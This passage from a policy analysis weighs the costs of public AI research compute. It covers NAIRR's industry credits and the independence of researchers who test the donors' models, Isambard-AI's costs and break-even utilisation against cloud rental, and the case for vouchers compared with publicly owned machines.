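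Money for staff may also be harder to win than compute. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's funding rate for grants fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal 2025. NAIRR's approval rate is about 58%. NAIRR also expects teams to be ready to start, and Antypas lists 11 federal agencies that fund its researchers. A safety group that can't pay salaries will struggle to use compute hours even if it gets them.

Survey evidence on this is weak. Voltage Park, which sells computing, cites a Stanford survey in which 51% of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to responsible AI, and 45% named resource or budget constraints. Budget constraints can include salaries as well as chips, and the survey covered organisations' own responsible-AI measures rather than safety research. Still, it gives no reason to think that computing is the main obstacle everywhere. OpenMined's *Two Years In*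 also reports that putting resources on a website isn't enough, because researchers need training and practical help.

### Depending on the companies under study

A researcher who tests an AI company's model using free credits from that company has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that universities need enough capacity to check claims about AI without depending on the companies they are evaluating. It also warns that cloud credits may steer research towards topics that suit the donor's platform. The paper is a narrative review that explains how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

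NAIRR's procedures give companies some opportunity to influence research. Every organisation that provides resources, including companies, has staff on the committee that matches approved projects to machines and credits. Researchers who ask only for government-funded resources can hide their request from the companies. Those who want to test a company's model with its donated credits can't, so the company may learn about the test before it starts. None of this shows that a company has blocked or softened critical work, but the records wouldn't show whether a researcher had chosen a safer topic instead.

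Donors can also stop giving. By September 2025, NAIRR's slides listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud as "on pause", and they were still on pause in January 2026. The slides give no reason, and the companies may simply have supplied everything they promised. A group whose next experiment depended on one of those clouds would still have needed another source of compute.

Defenders of company credits usually argue that there would be less research without them. Antypas says working with companies gave NAIRR a much richer set of resources than public funding alone would have. By the end of March 2025, 172 projects had support from industry and 266 from government agencies, with some counted in both groups. The argument is even stronger for closed models, because only the developer can grant access or license someone else to do so.

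But a public funder could pay for that access instead. Matching OpenAI's entire $1 million pledge would cost less than 3% of CloudBank's $37 million award, and the funder could choose the projects itself. Taxpayers would pay more and the seller would gain more than under a donation, but safety researchers wouldn't owe their access to the company they were testing. That seems a good trade for this kind of research, especially since queries cost so little compared with salaries.

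Even if a funder bought the credits, the company would keep some control over the research. Paying customers must still accept its terms of service, which, as Marciniak notes, can define what research it permits, and the company can suspend their accounts. A funder could try to negotiate an exception for safety testing when it buys credits in bulk. Researchers who study an open model on someone else's chips avoid most of this problem, though they must follow the model's licence and may be studying a weaker system than the ones the public uses.

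## Publicly owned machines as the alternative to buying cloud time

With vouchers and credits, a cloud company owns the machines. A government can instead buy a computer and give researchers time on it. The money then goes to a chip maker, a system builder, an electricity supplier and the staff who run the machine. For Isambard-AI, Britain's fastest supercomputer, enough of the costs are public to estimate how much each gets.

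### Where the money for Isambard-AI goes

The British government paid £225 million to build Isambard-AI and is paying £75 million to run it for five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100 GPU with a general-purpose processor that Nvidia also designs. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* values the chips at about £25,000 each.

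| Recipient | Five-year total | How estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | £136 million | 5,448 chips at £25,000 |
| HPE, the system builder, and other suppliers | £89 million | Rest of the building cost |
| Electricity supplier | £44 million | 5 megawatts around the clock, at an assumed 20p per kilowatt-hour |
| Staff | £14 million | 35 people, at an assumed £80,000 a year each |
| Maintenance and other running costs | £17 million | Rest of the running costs |

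*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), written by the machine's designers, also puts power first among the running costs and staff second. The split between Nvidia and HPE is less certain, because the £25,000 may include a markup that HPE keeps. If Nvidia did receive £136 million, and earned the same operating margin as in its October 2026 results, its operating profit was about £91 million, or 30% of everything the state will spend.

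HPE won the contract in mid-October 2023, about a month after the government announced the project, which left little time to bargain. At $1.33 to the pound, Isambard cost about $60 million per megawatt to build. Cape Fear Advisors collected building costs for other projects that range from $43 million to $57 million per megawatt. Those projects are newer and use different chips, so the gap doesn't prove that Bristol overpaid.

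### What an hour costs

Isambard's 5,448 chips can supply 238.6 million GPU-hours over five years. Dividing £300 million by that gives £1.26, or $1.68, per available hour. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that Isambard runs at more than 90% of capacity. At 90%, each hour used costs $1.86.

Completed H100 rentals at specialist clouds averaged $2.74 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes. The cheapest GH200 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* cost $2.29 in early September. Owning is cheaper than renting by the hour if

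utilisation > cost per available hour / rental price

At $2.74, the break-even utilisation is 61%. The result depends heavily on how long the machine stays in service. The table keeps running costs at £15 million a year.

| Years in service | Cost per available hour | Break-even at $2.29 | Break-even at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.99 | 87% | 73% |
| 5 | $1.68 | 73% | 61% |
| 6 | $1.47 | 64% | 54% |

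These figures leave out interest. If the government could otherwise earn or save 4% a year on the £225 million, the five-year break-even at $2.74 rises from 61% to 67%.

Falling rents matter more. If rents start at $2.74 and drop by 20% a year, they average $1.84 over five years, and owning is cheaper only above 91% utilisation. Isambard would then cost about the same as renting. But rents don't always fall as chips age. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, describes H100 rents rising 22% in a month, to $3.28, four years after the chip's launch.

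Published comparisons differ widely on how heavily a machine must be used before owning it costs less than renting. Rogers (2025), in *Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments*, put the break-even utilisation at 33% before Amazon cut its GPU prices by up to 44% in mid-2025, and at 38% afterwards. The 38% figure uses an average cloud price of $59, which Rogers labels as monthly but which only makes sense as an hourly price for a machine with eight H100s. That is about $7.40 per chip-hour, which implies that owning costs about $2.80 per available chip-hour. At October's rental rate of $2.74, the same private cluster would cost more than renting even if it were never idle. An outdated SemiAnalysis estimate put the full cost of an H100 at $1.525 an hour, even for a poorly run data centre that borrowed at 13%.

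Owning machines costs far less than paying a hyperscaler's list price, but it saves much less compared with renting from a specialist cloud and may save nothing compared with a long lease. Isambard costs about $16 million per megawatt a year, including power and staff, while clouds earn $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt a year on the five-year contracts in Cape Fear Advisors' figures. Many of those contracts are also for newer chips, which do more computing per megawatt. Much of the saving from ownership therefore seems to come from committing for five years, which a government could also do as a tenant. Either way, the state would pay for any hours the machines were idle.

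### What ownership changes

A public owner doesn't charge researchers with grants more than others and has no reason to charge egress fees. Isambard's designers planned for containers, open standards and transfers to commercial clouds, so a group can move its work elsewhere fairly cheaply. Isambard's users still paid nothing when rental prices jumped in 2026.

Nvidia still keeps its margin and its hold on software when the public owns the machines. As Davies and Vipra note, Nvidia's GPUs require its own programming software, CUDA. Researchers who write CUDA code on one public machine give the government a reason to buy Nvidia chips for the next. Britain has some experience with another supplier, because Dawn, a public supercomputer in Cambridge, uses about 1,000 Intel GPUs. A second supplier helps the government negotiate only if researchers are willing to adapt their code.

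A government can also own the system builder. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing body, chose the French company Bull to lead its €387 million LUMI-AI contract, Bull's first major deal since France renationalised it (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). French taxpayers own any profit Bull makes on the machine, but not the money Bull pays its chip supplier.

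Public machines also become outdated. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that in the year to November 2026, Isambard fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Both belong to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), whose first stage cost £250 million. The government has pledged more than £1 billion to make it 20 times larger by 2030. If £1 billion has to pay for all the growth, each unit of capacity must cost about a fifth of what it did in the first stage. A government that expects prices to fall that fast has good reason to delay some of its purchases.

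### Who gets the free hours

Isambard had around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. In every call for applications, researchers have requested more hours than the machine could provide, and in some calls they have requested ten times the hours available. A committee at UKRI, the national research funder, decides who gets the hours.

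Academics get about three quarters of the time and companies the rest. At $2.74 an hour, the companies' quarter is worth about $29 million a year. One of them, Cosine, is training a language model that it plans to offer to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers. TechInformed reports that about 5% of the machine is reserved for research at the University of Bristol, which hosts it. That share is worth around $6 million a year.

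Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that charging a fee would push out some socially valuable projects. That is a good argument for giving academics free access, but a weaker one for giving it to companies. If companies used as much at the market rate as they do for free, their fees would more than cover Isambard's running costs of about $20 million a year. They would probably use less, but academics could have the hours they gave up. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) explains that EuroHPC lets companies use its machines in return for a commitment to publish their results.

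In a May 2026 survey, 87% of Isambard's users said they couldn't have done their work without free access. This suggests high additionality, although users who depend on free access have an incentive to say they need it. The figure is also a share of users, not of computing hours, so it could be quite different for the few projects that use the most computing.

Another survey, by the consultancy Technopolis, found that national facilities meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing. Technopolis also estimates that demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. The two figures can't both be right if they measure the same demand, because supplying 15% of 33 billion hours would take about 565,000 H100s running nonstop, or more than 100 machines the size of Isambard. The survey overrepresented people who already use national machines, so the 15% is probably much too high.

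### Do public purchases add chips?

When factories are at full capacity, a government that buys chips mostly takes them from other buyers. In the simple competitive model, the share of a purchase that comes from new production is e_S / (e_S + e_D), and the rest comes from buyers who drop out as the price rises. With the elasticities assumed earlier for the first few months, 0.1 for supply (e_S) and 0.4 for demand (e_D), only 20% is new. An order the size of Isambard's would add about 1,090 chips to world production and take 4,360 from other buyers. With the elasticities for several years, 4 and 1, it would add about 4,360 and take 1,090.

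Nvidia's gain also depends on whether it had sold out. If it had, and would have sold the same chips to someone else at the same price, the British order brought it no extra profit, because it would have earned the £91 million on those chips anyway. In that case, part of the burden of the subsidy fell on whoever had to wait for chips.

Researchers with vouchers compete for the same chips as other customers when clouds are full, but they can use idle machines without anyone adding new chips. A public computer could also displace private ones, as public housing displaces private housing, if researchers used it instead of renting from clouds. The 87% figure suggests that few of Isambard's users would have rented much cloud time.

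In late November 2026, when The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers, a public order would have displaced fewer buyers, and a government could have bargained harder than Bristol could in 2023. These conditions may not last. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect data centres to open so quickly that chips could become the bottleneck.

### Sharing the cost of a machine

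In 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for up to ten state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, with at most one award per state or region. States, universities, companies and philanthropists are to pool resources to build and run the machines. NSF will pay for coordination, training and specialist staff, which a compute voucher doesn't cover.

Ten equal awards would be $10 million each. Little of that would go directly to chip makers, but the awards could attract much larger sums that would. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell all intend to support participants, and each would like the hubs to buy its products. A hub could protect itself by choosing its hardware through open bidding before it accepts any gifts. How much the programme adds depends on whether the partners' contributions are new, since a state that had already planned a supercomputer might just rename it a hub.

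New York's leading universities share machines through the Empire AI consortium. California's plan for a public cluster, CalCompute, had got no further than a bill to set up a study commission when Nagar and Eaves wrote in August 2025. They estimate that the national NAIRR pilot offered computing equal to roughly 5,000 H100s, about as much as Isambard alone. EuroHPC is far larger, with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and plans for nine new supercomputers.

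Buyers who pool their orders can also make sellers compete with lessors. Suppose ten universities each want 100 chips for five years. Together they could invite bids to sell them a 1,000-chip cluster and separate bids to lease them the same capacity, with power, storage and data transfer included in both. If the best lease costs less than owning, they should take the lease. Unlike in India's auction, only the lowest bidder should get the contract.

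### The case for vouchers

Vouchers are much faster than building a public machine, because a group with a voucher can start as soon as a cloud has a machine free. Isambard was built unusually quickly, and its 168-chip phase-one system was running two weeks after the prefabricated data centre arrived. Even so, the full machine did not open until July 2025, almost two years after the government's first call with Bristol and about half a year later than its designers had planned. Britain's next national supercomputer was still in procurement in autumn 2026, and EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will run it, expects service to begin in early 2028.

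A voucher holder can choose which machine to use. The H100 design was almost three years old when Isambard opened, and a voucher holder could have rented a newer chip. One group may need a single GPU for a year, another a thousand for a weekend, and a third access to a closed commercial model. With vouchers, the state doesn't have to guess years ahead what researchers will want, or keep the hardware if it guesses wrong. The Uptime Institute (2025) called buying dedicated AI equipment a considerable risk for organisations that don't yet know how they will use it.

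Consultants found that Britain's compute spending returned about £6 for every pound. If that is right, it supports paying for more research computing, but it doesn't show whether the government should own the machines or rent them.

A funder can both own chips and rent them, as long as it applies the break-even test to the last chip it buys and not to the average. Suppose researchers always need 2,000 chips and need another 2,000 half the time. If the state owned all 4,000, average utilisation would be 75%, above the 61% break-even, but the second 2,000 would be busy only 50% of the time. At $1.68 per available hour, owning all 4,000 costs $6,720 an hour. Owning 2,000 and giving out vouchers for the rest, at $2.74 per hour used, costs an average of $6,100 an hour, or 9% less. During a shortage, rented chips may not be available at all, so a funder that can't let its researchers wait should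 own somewhat more than 2,000.
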